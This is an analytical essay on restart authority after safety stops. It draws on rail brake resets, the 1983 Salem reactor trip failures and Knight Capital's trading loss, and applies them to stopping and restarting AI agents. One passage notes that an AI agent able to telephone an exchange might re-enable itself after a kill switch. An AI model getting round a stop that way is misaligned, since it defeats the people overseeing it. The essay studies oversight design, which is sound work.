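The veto applies to AI best where the party at risk controls something the system needs. The company with the payment agent can revoke the agent's access to its bank account, and the firm that runs the model cannot restore it. This works like a padlock as long as the agent has no other route to the money. A dashboard note asking engineers not to restart the agent is only a tag, because they can ignore it. Revoking access protects only the company that holds the account, and that company may restore access while its suppliers are still at risk.

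## Train drivers who reset the emergency brake and carried on

Lockout lets the people a restart could injure veto it, while on Britain's railways the veto belongs to the signaller, who controls the signals and sets the routes in an area and may be miles from the train. When an automatic brake stops a train that has passed a red signal, the driver can release the brake from the cab but may not go on without the signaller's permission. Dozens of drivers have gone on without it, which the industry calls "reset and continue".

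### How the brake works

British railways finished installing the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) in 2003, at about 13,000 signals. The industry's Train Protection Strategy Group describes it in a draft, *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015). Two transmitters lie between the rails at a signal and are live only while it is red. If a train passes over them while they are live, a receiver on board detects them and the brakes come on, whatever the train's speed. Another pair, further back, stops trains that approach the red signal too fast. Similar pairs do the same at some speed restrictions and at the buffers at the end of a line.

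The brakes stay on for about 60 seconds to make sure the train stops. Meanwhile, a light flashes in the cab until the driver presses a button to acknowledge it. The brakes release once the driver has pressed the button and the time is up. The train still doesn't move until the driver applies power, so the reset and the start are separate acts, as they are under the machinery rule.

Under the railway's Rule Book, a driver whom TPWS has stopped must contact the signaller immediately, according to *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), a report by the government's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). The equipment doesn't check whether the driver has done so. A red signal often protects a junction. Another train may be about to cross the track ahead, and the signaller may have set the points, the movable rails that steer trains from one track to another, for that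 train. A driver who has already passed the signal can't tell from the cab whether the way is clear.

### Purley, 18 August 2006

In RAIB's report, a freight driver was taking eighteen empty wagons from a yard at Purley, on the main line between London and Brighton. He first had to push them back into platform 4, where he stopped so close to his signal that he couldn't see it from his seat. He could see a green signal, but it was for platform 5, where a passenger train was about to leave on a route that crossed his. Both trains moved off. The freight train passed its red signal, and TPWS stopped it 35 metres further on. The passenger driver saw the danger and braked before leaving the platform.

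Less than 45 seconds later the freight train was moving again. Its driver had avoided the 60-second wait by taking out the key that activates the cab's controls and putting it back in, which cleared the brake in about half the time. RAIB found that other freight drivers used the same shortcut. After restarting, the train forced its way through points that the signaller had set for the passenger train, and damaged them.

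The signaller, in a control centre at Three Bridges, saw on his panel that the train was still moving. He had no direct radio link to that locomotive, so he turned the next available signal red. The driver stopped there, about 1.5 kilometres beyond the first red signal, and didn't learn what he had done until he rang from the trackside telephone. The train left at 13:40, more than two and a half hours after the first stop, with a different driver and after an engineer had checked its brakes.

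### Why drivers disbelieved the brake

The driver could not explain why he had reset TPWS and carried on. RAIB thought he had probably taken the stop for a false alarm. TPWS had stopped him at Purley twice before for no reason that he or the investigators could find. That morning he had pressed an override button on his way out of the yard to prevent a third stop, but the override expired after a minute.

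By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped 929 trains that had passed red signals, and the Train Protection Strategy Group counted 41 cases in which the driver reset it and continued. That is about one in twenty-three, so most drivers seem to have followed the rule. The exceptions still matter a good deal, because each of those trains had already passed a red signal. RAIB's Purley report cites an estimate by RSSB, an industry-owned safety body, that the risk from trains passing red signals fell by 92% in the six years to March 2007, mostly because of TPWS. RSSB also estimated that the railway was losing a further benefit, equal to 13% of the remaining risk, because some drivers reset TPWS and continued.

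The cab displays didn't make it clear to drivers why the brakes had come on. The same light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, approached something too fast, or been stopped by the older Automatic Warning System. That system sounds a horn as a train nears a signal that isn't green, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge the horn within two or three seconds. TPWS had no separate alarm for passing a red signal, and on many older trains its panel was outside the driver's main field of view. In simulations RSSB ran for *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS*, drivers correctly identified the cause of the braking only 65% of the time.

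Resetting was also routine. Drivers acknowledge a TPWS stop with the same button they press to silence the horn whenever they approach a signal that isn't green. Many TPWS stops happened at speed restrictions and buffers rather than at red signals. Drivers set off the sensors there by going one or two miles per hour too fast, often when they felt fully in control of the train.

RSSB estimated that there were about three times as many brake applications as drivers correctly reported. The unreported ones happened mostly at speed restrictions and buffers. A driver who did not report one avoided a call to the signaller, a written report and possibly disciplinary action, and usually nothing bad happened. Not reporting could become a habit, much as people stop reading an AI agent's confirmation prompts. The habit becomes dangerous when the same flashing light means the train has passed a red signal.

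### Two deliberate acts, one mistaken belief

On the evening of 21 June 2020 a Chiltern Railways driver passed a red signal at nearly 60 mph on London Underground's Metropolitan line. Trains there rely on a mechanical device called a tripcock instead of TPWS. When a signal is red, an arm beside the track rises and strikes a lever on any passing train, applying the emergency brake. The driver reset the tripcock about five seconds after the train stopped and drove off about four seconds later, according to RAIB's *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss, Chalfont & Latimer station* (2021). The train ran through a junction that the signaller had set for another train, crossed onto the wrong track and stopped 23 metres from an Underground train at the platform.

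The driver said he had not noticed the red signal and thought the lever had hit an animal or some high ballast. He had reason to expect false alarms. Chiltern's trains also run on the national network, where its routes have no such arms, so every tripcock stop there is false. The company's drivers report more than 100 of these a year.

Fatigue probably explains why the driver missed the signal, but RAIB could not say whether it also affected his decision to restart. He had restarted without the signaller's authority at least twice before, after a TPWS stop in 2007 and after a stop by another protection system in 2015, so habit is a plausible but unproven explanation.

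At both Purley and Chalfont, the driver reset the brake and started the train in two separate, deliberate acts. That would satisfy the machinery rule, but neither driver seems to have used the pause to look for a reason not to start. Each had apparently decided before the reset that the brake had applied in error, and he learned nothing before applying power that could change his mind. A third button would not have helped, since the same person would have pressed it with the same belief.

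A longer pause helps little if the driver treats it as a nuisance. The 60-second pause at Purley gave the driver time to call the signaller, but he thought the proper procedure was too slow, and RAIB lists that view among the factors that contributed to the incident.

London Underground's own trains had a limiter that held them to 10 mph for three minutes after a tripcock reset, regardless of the driver's judgement. The Chiltern train had no limiter. RAIB found a 2002 letter implying that the two companies thought one unnecessary because the rules already forbade Chiltern's drivers to pass a red signal without authority. But a limiter would have helped when a driver broke that rule. At 10 mph, the train would have taken about two minutes to reach the junction, but it got there in less than one.

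RAIB recommended that Chiltern review the risks of resetting such equipment on Underground lines. Stewart (2025), writing for the rail regulator, reported that the recommendation was closed. Closure means the regulator plans no further action, but does not show that Chiltern fitted the limiter.

### Clearer panels, fewer false alarms and more monitoring

The industry began working on reset and continue in 2004. It adjusted the sensors at buffers so that a train whose speedometer showed 10 mph would no longer set them off, and the regulator exempted about 300 speed restrictions from needing sensors. In 2005 the industry changed the rules on which stops drivers had to report. By 2020 the Rule Book did not require drivers to call the signaller if TPWS had stopped the train as it approached buffers. Fewer pointless calls should make drivers take the remaining ones more seriously. But to use the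 exception, drivers must work out why the brake came on, which many found difficult.

In RSSB's simulations, a prototype of a better panel raised the share of correct diagnoses from 65% to 92%. After Purley, RAIB recommended that industry standards require panels to identify a stop at a red signal, if reasonably practicable, and prevent drivers from clearing the brake with the key. RSSB's board decided in July 2007 that making these changes compulsory was not reasonably practicable.

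RSSB then tested more designs in *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, a project that ran until 2009. The preferred panel has three lights, gives spoken warnings and blocks the shortcut. The industry chose to require it on new trains but let each company decide about its existing ones. RSSB's *Retrofitting In-Cab TPWS* describes a model, last updated in 2018, that estimates how much changing a fleet's panels would reduce risk. Companies use it to work out whether the change is worth the cost.

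Training had been weak too. A 1999 training video from the Purley driver's employer did not mention contacting the signaller, and the manager responsible for assessing him had never had TPWS training. When another company first ran TPWS exercises in a simulator, its drivers commonly failed to realise that TPWS had stopped them, or switched the controls off and on again. When the signaller asked whether they had isolated TPWS, drivers often offered to go and do it, which would have disabled the protection. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, these drivers may have known the rules but failed to recognise when the rules applied. RSSB produced an interactive DVD that lets drivers and signallers practise such situations together.

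Monitoring had a clearer effect. One company began checking its trains' data recorders every day for brake applications, and the number that drivers failed to report fell almost to zero. Drivers have less to gain by keeping quiet if they know the company will find out. The result only concerns reporting, though, and a driver could still restart first and report later.

Reset-and-continue events seem to have become rarer. The industry had recorded 30 by the end of 2008 and only 11 more in the following six years. Between 2005 and 2014, TPWS stopped trains at red signals about once every five days. At that rate, the share of stopped drivers who reset and continued would have fallen from about 6% to 2.5%. This is a rough estimate from small numbers, and it can't show which of the changes helped. RSSB's *Train operations*, from its annual report for 2022/23, found no material improvement in ten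 years in either the number of times drivers passed red signals or the resulting risk.

### Why the signaller decides

At Purley, the driver could see two green signals ahead, which strengthened his belief that he had permission to go. He knew more than the signaller about his own locomotive, but the danger came from the passenger train. The signaller knew the green signals were for that train because he had set its route, and his panel showed which stretches of track had trains on them.

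Perez traces this division of authority to the early railways, where stopping one train changed what the trains around it could safely do. Many people, including guards and gatekeepers, could order a stop with detonators, small explosive charges clipped to the rail that went off under a train's wheels. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Modern drivers who hear nothing from the signaller after a TPWS stop likewise have no permission to move.

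The person restarting an AI agent may be in the same position as the driver. An engineer can see from the payment agent's log that the program is working again, but only the bank's records show which payments went through. Permission to restart should therefore come from somebody who has checked those records, even if the engineer resets and starts the agent.

Signallers make mistakes too. The Train Protection Strategy Group warns that they may overlook some of the TPWS equipment in their area and at first tell a driver there is none nearby, which would reassure a driver who already suspects a false alarm. The call still helps, because the signaller has different information and may notice what the driver has missed.

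But the driver can physically release the brake without the signaller's permission. Letting only the signaller release it would prevent this. It would also leave a train stranded whenever the equipment failed or the driver and signaller could not reach each other, perhaps in a tunnel or with a fire on board.

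## The Salem reactor in 1983: restarting before the cause was known

The train drivers at Purley and Chalfont restarted because they thought the brake had stopped them in error. The staff of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey made a different mistake in February 1983. A reactor's automatic shutdown failed, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand. The staff thought the automatic shutdown had worked, so they decided to restart the reactor. Within a day and a half of that decision, the automatic shutdown failed again.

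### Two ways to open a breaker

A reactor shuts down when its control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. At Salem's Unit 1, the electricity that held the rods up passed through two circuit breakers, and the rods fell if either one opened. Engineers call this kind of shutdown a trip, or a scram.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic protection system used the undervoltage device, a coil that released a latch when it lost voltage. As with the hydraulic press, a broken wire would have had the same effect as a stop signal, but the latch still had to move for the breaker to open. The other device, the shunt trip, needed power to work, and only the manual switch supplied that power. Because the manual switch operated both devices, a stuck latch could block an automatic trip without blocking a manual one.

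### 22 February: a failure hidden by 3.6 seconds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, described the events in answers to Senator Joseph Biden. According to the NRC (1983), Unit 1 was at 20% power and coming back up after refuelling when operators tried to switch between electricity supplies at 9:55 p.m. on 22 February. Part of the plant lost power. The operators lost a coolant pump, the normal lighting, and control of the pump that fed water to the steam generators. The water in one steam generator soon fell so low that the protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened.

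The control room supervisor had seen the trouble coming and ordered a manual trip at about the same time as the automatic signal. Dircks (1983), the NRC's executive director for operations, reported in *Salem Restart Evaluation* that the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back on. The manual trip came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal and shut down the reactor.

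With so many alarms sounding, the operators didn't notice that the automatic trip had failed. They also cleared the panel that showed which alarm had come first, without noting which one it was. But a computer had printed a list of events with their times. The staff who reviewed the shutdown apparently used the list only to check the order of events. The automatic signal came first and the breakers opened afterwards, so it looked as if the signal had opened them. If it had, they would have opened almost at once, but nobody calculated the time between the two events, and no procedure explicitly required it. The plant reported to the NRC that the automatic signal had tripped the reactor.

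The review concentrated on the electrical fault and the other visible problems. The plant's assistant general manager was convinced that staff had understood and corrected these problems, and approved the restart on the afternoon of 23 February. The manager had the authority to do so and had evidence about why the reactor had needed to shut down, but lacked reliable evidence about what had stopped it.

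### 25 February: the second failure

At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator again fell too low and both breakers again stayed closed. The operators tripped the reactor manually about 25 seconds later, but Dircks reported that they took about half an hour to recognise that the protection system had failed. They doubted the alarm because they had seen problems with other alarm panels.

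Technicians traced the fault to the undervoltage devices about two hours after the trip. The next day, in response to questions from the NRC, plant staff reread the printout from 22 February and discovered the earlier failure.

Neither failure caused any harm, because the reactor was at low power and the operators shut it down quickly. The NRC considered what could have happened if the plant had lost all its normal feedwater at full power. If the reactor had not tripped within about a minute and a half, the pressure could have risen enough to deform valves needed for emergency cooling. If the operators had at least shut down the turbine after 30 seconds, the agency expected little or no damage to the fuel. A serious accident would probably have required further failures or a slower response, but the automatic trip was supposed to protect the plant without depending on quick operators or on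 everything else working.

NRC staff mainly blamed the failure on excessive wear, which a lack of lubrication and poor maintenance had accelerated. The two breakers were meant to back each other up, but both had the same weak part and poor maintenance. Investigators could not establish exactly how the latches had stuck, partly because someone had lubricated the failed devices after the event. The devices then worked, and nobody could reproduce the failure.

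There had been warnings when single breakers failed at Salem's Unit 2 in August 1982 and January 1983. After the second failure, the company serviced the breakers on Unit 1. Dircks noted that these breakers had worked during reactor trips on 20 February, two days before they failed. A successful trip was only weak evidence that they would work next time.

### The evidence for the second restart

This time the NRC's commissioners decided whether the reactor could restart. The company installed new undervoltage devices, which the manufacturer had tested 25 times each. It then tested them ten more times in the breakers, without a failure. The NRC also required tests before every future startup, unless staff had completed them in the previous 24 hours. Staff had to test the undervoltage device, the shunt trip and the manual switches separately. A single test with the manual switch could have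 missed a stuck latch, because the shunt trip could still have opened the breaker, as happened on 22 February.

Testing can also wear out the equipment it checks. Frequent operation may have contributed to the original failures, and NRC staff rejected a proposal to test the shunt trips weekly because of the extra wear.

The staff were satisfied that they had found and resolved the underlying causes, and the commissioners agreed to the restart. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky disagreed, telling Biden that the documents behind the decision were not a sound basis for it because they left out some of the most important safety violations by the plant's management. Those violations appeared in the papers for a later enforcement action, in which the NRC proposed a penalty of $850,000, its largest up to then according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. Gilinsky's objection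 shows a limit of moving the restart decision to a regulator, because the regulator may also decide with incomplete information.

### What Generic Letter 83-28 required

Other plants besides Salem had weak restart reviews. An NRC task force published its findings in April 1983 as NUREG-1000, and its members presented them to the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to the minutes (ACRS, 1983), most American plants lacked detailed procedures for restarting after a trip, conservative criteria for allowing a restart, and thorough, independent reviews. Most had some kind of control room computer but did not use it to analyse trips. The task force named the Oconee plant as an exception.

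On 8 July the NRC sent all operating plants *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), known as Generic Letter 83-28. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance that should trip the reactor but doesn't. In the letter, the NRC asked plants to make sure they fully understood the cause of an unscheduled shutdown and how the safety equipment had responded before restarting. The staff at Salem had looked for the cause but had not properly checked the equipment's response.

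The letter's enclosure, which Public Service Company of Colorado (1986) reproduced in a later filing, set out what each plant's post-trip review had to cover:

1. Criteria for deciding whether a restart is acceptable.
2. The responsibilities and authority of the people who carry out the review.
3. The qualifications and training those people need.
4. Sources of information detailed enough to reconstruct the event accurately.
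5. Methods for comparing what happened with how the plant should have behaved, including whether its safety equipment met its specifications.
6. Criteria for deciding when an event needs an independent assessment, and guidelines for preserving physical evidence.

Each plant also had to combine these into a systematic procedure. The fifth item would have been the most useful on 23 February, because a reviewer who compared the printed times with how fast a breaker should open would have found the failure. The third item matters too, because the reviewers at Salem had the printout but did not interpret it correctly. The sixth covers both hardware and software, and addresses the problem of the lubricated latch. An AI developer that kept its logs and model weights after a failure would follow the same principle.

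NRC staff were also considering whether operators should trip the reactor manually as soon as they saw an automatic trip signal, without checking whether the automatic trip had worked. E. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, objected that this would conceal failures of the automatic system. An immediate manual trip could repeat what happened on 22 February every time. But waiting to see whether the automatic trip worked would lose seconds that may matter. Under the staff's proposal, operators would trip first and check the automatic system later. Salem's revised procedure likewise told operators to trip the reactor without stopping to evaluate the plant. Tripping first makes the emergency response safer but leaves more to find out in the review afterwards.

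### Restarting when nobody finds the cause

The cover letter's aim of full understanding before a restart was stricter than what the enclosure required. Under the enclosure, a plant needed an independent assessment when, for example, staff could not positively identify the cause. They should then consult a competent group, such as the plant's operations review committee, before anyone authorised the restart. The enclosure did not require the reactor to stay shut down until someone found the cause.

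Under Salem's new procedure, two senior members of the operations staff reviewed each trip, interviewed the people involved and attached the printouts. If the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked as designed, the operations manager could authorise a restart. If either was in doubt, a committee had to review an investigation, and the plant's general manager could allow the restart only after receiving the committee's recommendations and determining that the reactor could restart safely. NRC staff asked why the general manager did not make every decision. The company replied that the general manager or the assistant would always know the circumstances and could overrule the operations manager.

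In November 1985, John F. Doherty petitioned the NRC for a firmer rule, which would require any plant that could not determine the cause of a trip within eight hours to put its reactor into cold shutdown while staff studied the event further. In cold shutdown, a reactor has cooled down as well as stopped its chain reaction, so returning to power takes longer. Doherty pointed out that NUREG-1000 described a company that already had this policy.

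Public Service Company of Colorado, which ran the Fort St. Vrain reactor, opposed the petition. It argued that Generic Letter 83-28 had already dealt with the problem, and that its station manager could restart the reactor only after determining, among other things, that staff had found and corrected the cause. But the procedure it attached was less strict. If nobody had positively identified the cause, the station manager could decide whether staff had analysed the cause and its circumstances adequately, and take the review committee's recommendation into account.

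Such an exception is defensible, because some faults leave no trace and a plant that had to explain every one might never restart. But the word "adequately" does little to restrain a manager who wants the reactor back. A plant that restarts without knowing the cause needs especially good evidence that the automatic trip will work if the trouble returns. The staff at Salem understood the electrical fault fairly well, but running the reactor was still unsafe because the trip system was broken.

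### The cost of waiting and the cost of checking

A 1,000-megawatt reactor, roughly the size of Salem's, loses up to 24,000 megawatt-hours of output each day it is shut down, which gives its owner a strong reason to restart it. The NRC blamed the violations at Salem on insufficient management involvement, including too little attention to detail. Pressure to produce electricity may also have contributed, but the agency's account contains no direct evidence that it did.

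Checking also takes time. The NRC estimated that the requirements derived from the Salem events would take the industry 50,233 hours of work a year. But the check that could have prevented the first restart would have taken little work, because the staff already had the printout and only needed to compare the times. Management approved that restart in less than a day. After the second failure, the reactor was out of service for about two months. Stopping to repair the breakers on 23 February would also have reduced output, perhaps by a good deal, but it would have kept the company from running the reactor without a working automatic trip.

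### Who authorises restarts now

Generic Letter 83-28 left most restart decisions with the plants. Congress had asked why the NRC did not approve every restart, and the agency answered that there were too many trips to evaluate them all. Most occurred at low power because of problems controlling the feedwater, according to the ACRS minutes.

The NRC does take over the decision in some serious cases. After the Vogtle plant in Georgia lost vital electrical power in March 1990, its owner agreed to complete certain work before restarting. The NRC's regional administrator then agreed, in *Completion of Confirmation of Action Letter Commitments*, that the company had taken appropriate corrective action and that the plant could safely return to operation. An NRC manual chapter sets out a more formal process, in which a regional administrator can appoint an oversight panel and decide, with headquarters,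 whether the plant's corrective action programme is acceptable. The agency had been slower to write rules for its own decisions. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency's restart actions appeared reasonable but that it needed criteria for them.

In 1990 the NRC still listed the post-trip review as applying to all plants. The NRC's *Supplement 1 to Generic Letter 83-28* (1992) dropped the letter's requirements for life testing and periodic replacement of the breakers, but not the review. The review requirement has influenced plants mainly through the procedures they wrote in response, so the details differ from one plant to another. In the letter, the NRC had asked plants to report how far they conformed and what they planned to change, and a plant could decline an item if it gave a safety reason.

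### Checking what stopped an AI agent

A company could make Salem's mistake with an AI agent. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has an automatic spending limit, and it starts paying the same invoices repeatedly. The limit should halt the agent but doesn't. A few seconds later, an employee notices the payments and stops them by revoking the agent's bank access. The company finds and corrects the faulty invoice file, then restores access, assuming that the limit worked.

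To find out, someone would have to compare when the agent reached its limit with when it made its last payments. If the payments continued past the limit until the employee intervened, the limit failed, and correcting the file does not repair it. The company should then fix the limit and test it without using the employee's control, for instance by having the agent try to make an excessive payment in a test account. Otherwise, another faulty file may lead to excessive payments when no employee is there to stop them.

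## Trading systems: who turns order entry back on after a kill switch

Stockbrokers put automatic limits on their trading software, much as the company with the payment agent limits its spending. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had such limits in 2012 but had not connected the relevant ones to the program that sent its orders. When that program malfunctioned on 1 August, it kept trading for about 45 minutes. Stock exchanges now offer kill switches that can cut off a broker in Knight's position, and their rules cover who may restore the broker's access.

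### How Knight lost $460 million

The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the failure in the order settling its case against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's program received parent orders from elsewhere in the firm and filled them by sending smaller child orders to exchanges. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

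In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

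On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account whose $2 million limit did not trigger an automatic stop. Technicians then looked for the fault while the program was still connected to the market.

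After the program was stopped, Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### The attempted fix

During the 45 minutes, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so the flagged orders switched it on there too and made the problem worse.

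Going back to the last version that worked is a common and often good response to faulty software. Power Peg had sat on those servers for years without doing harm, but only because no orders had been switching it on, and by 1 August flagged orders were doing so. Knight restored the old software but didn't stop those orders from reaching the servers, which it needed to do to go back safely. If it had disconnected one server from the market and sent it a single flagged order, it would probably have found the fault.

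An earlier version of an AI agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the company with the payment agent brings back last month's version, but its bank has since changed the format of its payment confirmations. The old version doesn't recognise the new confirmations, so it treats its payments as failed and sends them again. Moving operations to an earlier version is one of the milder measures in the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act*. Someone should still test that version with current tools and data, since its past record comes from different conditions.

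Knight had also corrected an earlier fault too narrowly. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when trading began on Monday. Knight restricted that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist, so it could truthfully have said before the desk resumed that it had fixed the cause. But according to the SEC, it did not consider whether it could prevent its other systems from sending erroneous orders.

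### What a kill switch cancels and blocks

An exchange can refuse a broker's orders even if the broker can't stop its own software from sending them. Rule 7.19 of the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* sets out NYSE's controls, which involve trading firms and clearing firms. A trading firm enters orders on the exchange. A clearing firm is responsible for completing the resulting trades, and pays if the trading firm can't. Some trading firms clear their own trades.

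Under the rule, a trading firm can direct the exchange to cancel its unexecuted orders, block new ones, or both. Its clearing firm can do the same if the trading firm has authorised it. During a block, the trading firm can still cancel existing orders.

The exchange can also act automatically when a firm's trading for the day passes a preset limit. The main limit adds purchases and sales together, so a firm that has bought $6 million of shares and sold $5 million has used $11 million of its limit. Whoever sets the limit chooses whether the exchange notifies the firm, blocks new orders, or blocks them and cancels most of the existing ones. If the trading firm and the clearing firm set different limits, the lower one applies. The automatic block is like a protective stop on a machine, and the kill switch is like an emergency stop.

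Firms don't have to use any of these controls, and each exchange can refuse orders only on its own market. Nasdaq runs three American share markets and, according to its 2020 kill switch guide, counts a firm's trading separately on each. Its switch also doesn't cancel orders that Nasdaq has already passed on to other exchanges. A firm that trades on many exchanges would have to be cut off on each one, much like an agent whose parts run on different companies' computers.

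### Whose consent NYSE needs

After an automatic block, NYSE will not let a trading firm enter orders again without that firm's consent. It also needs the clearing firm's consent, but only if the trading firm has chosen to require it. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), the clearing firm is involved because it bears the risk of the trading firm's exposure.

The clearing firm's veto resembles a worker's padlock because its holder could be hurt by the restart. But OSHA gives workers the right to a lock, whereas a clearing firm on NYSE has a veto only if the trading firm grants it. A clearing firm could presumably demand the veto before agreeing to guarantee a firm's trades.

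The consent clause applies only to automatic blocks. When a firm has used the kill switch, the rule lets it later direct the exchange to reverse the block and doesn't mention a second consent. The rule also doesn't specify whether a trading firm may reverse a block that its clearing firm ordered. Machinery rules are stricter about restarting after an emergency stop than after a protective stop, but NYSE applies its extra consent requirement to automatic blocks.

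Neither route requires evidence that the problem has been fixed. NYSE expected that some firms with a duty to maintain orderly trading in particular stocks would "promptly reinstate themselves" after an automatic block. That is sensible if the limit was too low for a busy day, but the same consent would let a firm with a faulty program resume trading. A clearing firm can judge from the trading firm's positions whether it could bear further losses, but it probably can't tell whether the software is safe.

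A firm could reduce the danger by resuming trading slowly. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024) describes an optional control that NYSE added in June 2024 on the overall rate of a firm's orders. Although the rule doesn't require it, a firm returning after a fault could set a low rate and a small maximum order size until it trusted its program again, much as London Underground's limiter held a train to 10 mph after a reset.

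The consent clause seems to have stayed the same since 2023. A March 2024 SEC notice describes new credit limits, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (February 2026) changes only the provisions for brokers on the trading floor.

### A telephone call to Nasdaq

Nasdaq's 2020 guide tells a firm that has triggered the kill switch on Nasdaq's share markets to telephone the exchange's trade desk, which resets the limit. The guide mentions no one else who must consent. The firm's running total doesn't fall even if the firm cancels a trade, so to resume on the same day it presumably needs a higher limit or a new count. Either would let it trade more than it had originally thought safe.

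On Nasdaq's options market, a firm that has used the kill switch can enter orders again only after it makes a verbal request and exchange staff re-enable it. SEC (2015) approved this procedure, under which the exchange also tells the clearing firm about the return if the clearing firm has asked to know, though the clearing firm cannot veto it. Nasdaq has since proposed amending its options kill-switch rule as part of a move to a new trading platform, due to begin on 27 July 2026, so the procedure may have changed.

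Because re-entry requires a telephone call, a program that keeps retrying can't let itself back in, though an AI agent able to make calls might. The call also brings in a second person, as the call to the signaller does on the railway, but Nasdaq's published procedures don't mention any checks its staff must make before they agree.

Nasdaq has given clearing firms more influence over the limits. In a filing about its main share market, Nasdaq (2025) proposed letting a trading firm authorize its clearing firm to set and adjust these limits. The trading firm may take back control at any time, so this is a weak protection if the two disagree about a restart.

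### What regulators require of brokers

Brokers must also control their own systems. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires a broker with access to an exchange to maintain controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. NYSE Regulation's *Broker-Dealer Member Annual Compliance Memo* (2026) says that the exchange's controls only supplement a firm's own.

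Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC 2013). Among other failings, the SEC found that Knight had not given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They would also have needed guidance on when to reconnect it, but the rule sets no specific conditions for that. A broker that knowingly reconnected a faulty system would probably break the general duty to manage its risks.

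European Union law addresses the stop more directly. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets where they trade. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which would help a firm find the source of a fault and perhaps restart everything else first. The article does not cover who may resume trading or when.

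### Circuit breakers that end on a timer

American exchanges halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Nobody has to approve the restart after these halts, which are called market-wide circuit breakers.

| Fall in the index | Halt if it happens before 3:25 p.m. | Halt if it happens at 3:25 p.m. or later |
|---|---|---|
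| 7% | 15 minutes | none |
| 13% | 15 minutes | none |
| 20% | rest of the day | rest of the day |

The exchanges adopted these thresholds in 2013, and the breakers were still in their rulebooks in 2026. That year, the exchange operator MIAX proposed moving its version into a new rule on extraordinary volatility (MIAX, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2026).

After a 15-minute halt, each stock reopens through an auction. Traders can enter and cancel orders during the halt, but no trades take place. The exchange then finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands and carries out those trades together. This gives buyers time to respond, so the first trade doesn't depend on who is quickest. The exchange can delay the auction if buy and sell orders are too far out of balance, so the timer alone doesn't determine when trading restarts.

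Automatic resumption is easier to accept here because a sharp fall in prices doesn't mean anything is broken. Shares may be worth less than the day before. The halt gives people time to read the news, find money and reconsider their orders, and 15 minutes may be enough for that. If an official had to approve the restart, they would in effect be judging whether the new prices were right, and investors who needed to sell would not know how long they had to wait.

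Prices can keep falling after the timer runs out. On 16 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the index fell 7% almost as soon as trading began. The market reopened after 15 minutes, and the index ended the day about 12% down. The circuit breaker still worked as intended, since its purpose is to give people time to think.

A timed block would not have fixed Knight's fault, because waiting does not repair software. If the exchanges had blocked the firm for 15 minutes, Power Peg would have started sending orders again afterwards, since Knight's staff had not solved the problem even after half an hour. Pausing the affected stocks would not have fixed it either. In 37 of them, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. A pause would have given other traders time to think, but the program would have carried on when trading resumed. Likewise,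 if a government order halting a faulty AI system expires on a set date, the system could restart with the fault still in it.

### A timer or a second consent for an AI agent

The payment agent might reach its spending limit because many invoices fall due at the end of the month, or because it is paying the same invoice repeatedly. In the first case, the company could safely let it resume after an hour, once staff have had a chance to look, but in the second it would start overpaying again. Nobody may know the cause when the limit halts the agent, so the stop should last until someone has found out.

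The company's bank could take the clearing firm's role. It would have good reason to ask what had gone wrong before restoring the agent's access if it had agreed to cover mistaken payments, and less reason if it bore none of the loss. The company also shouldn't be able to withdraw the requirement for the bank's consent during an emergency, unlike in the arrangement in Nasdaq's 2025 filing.

Even then, the bank would be protecting its own money. Knight's trades moved market prices, and some other traders got worse prices as a result. NYSE's consent rule would have given them no say in whether Knight resumed trading. The payment agent's suppliers would be in the same position.

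## AI agents that software restarts automatically

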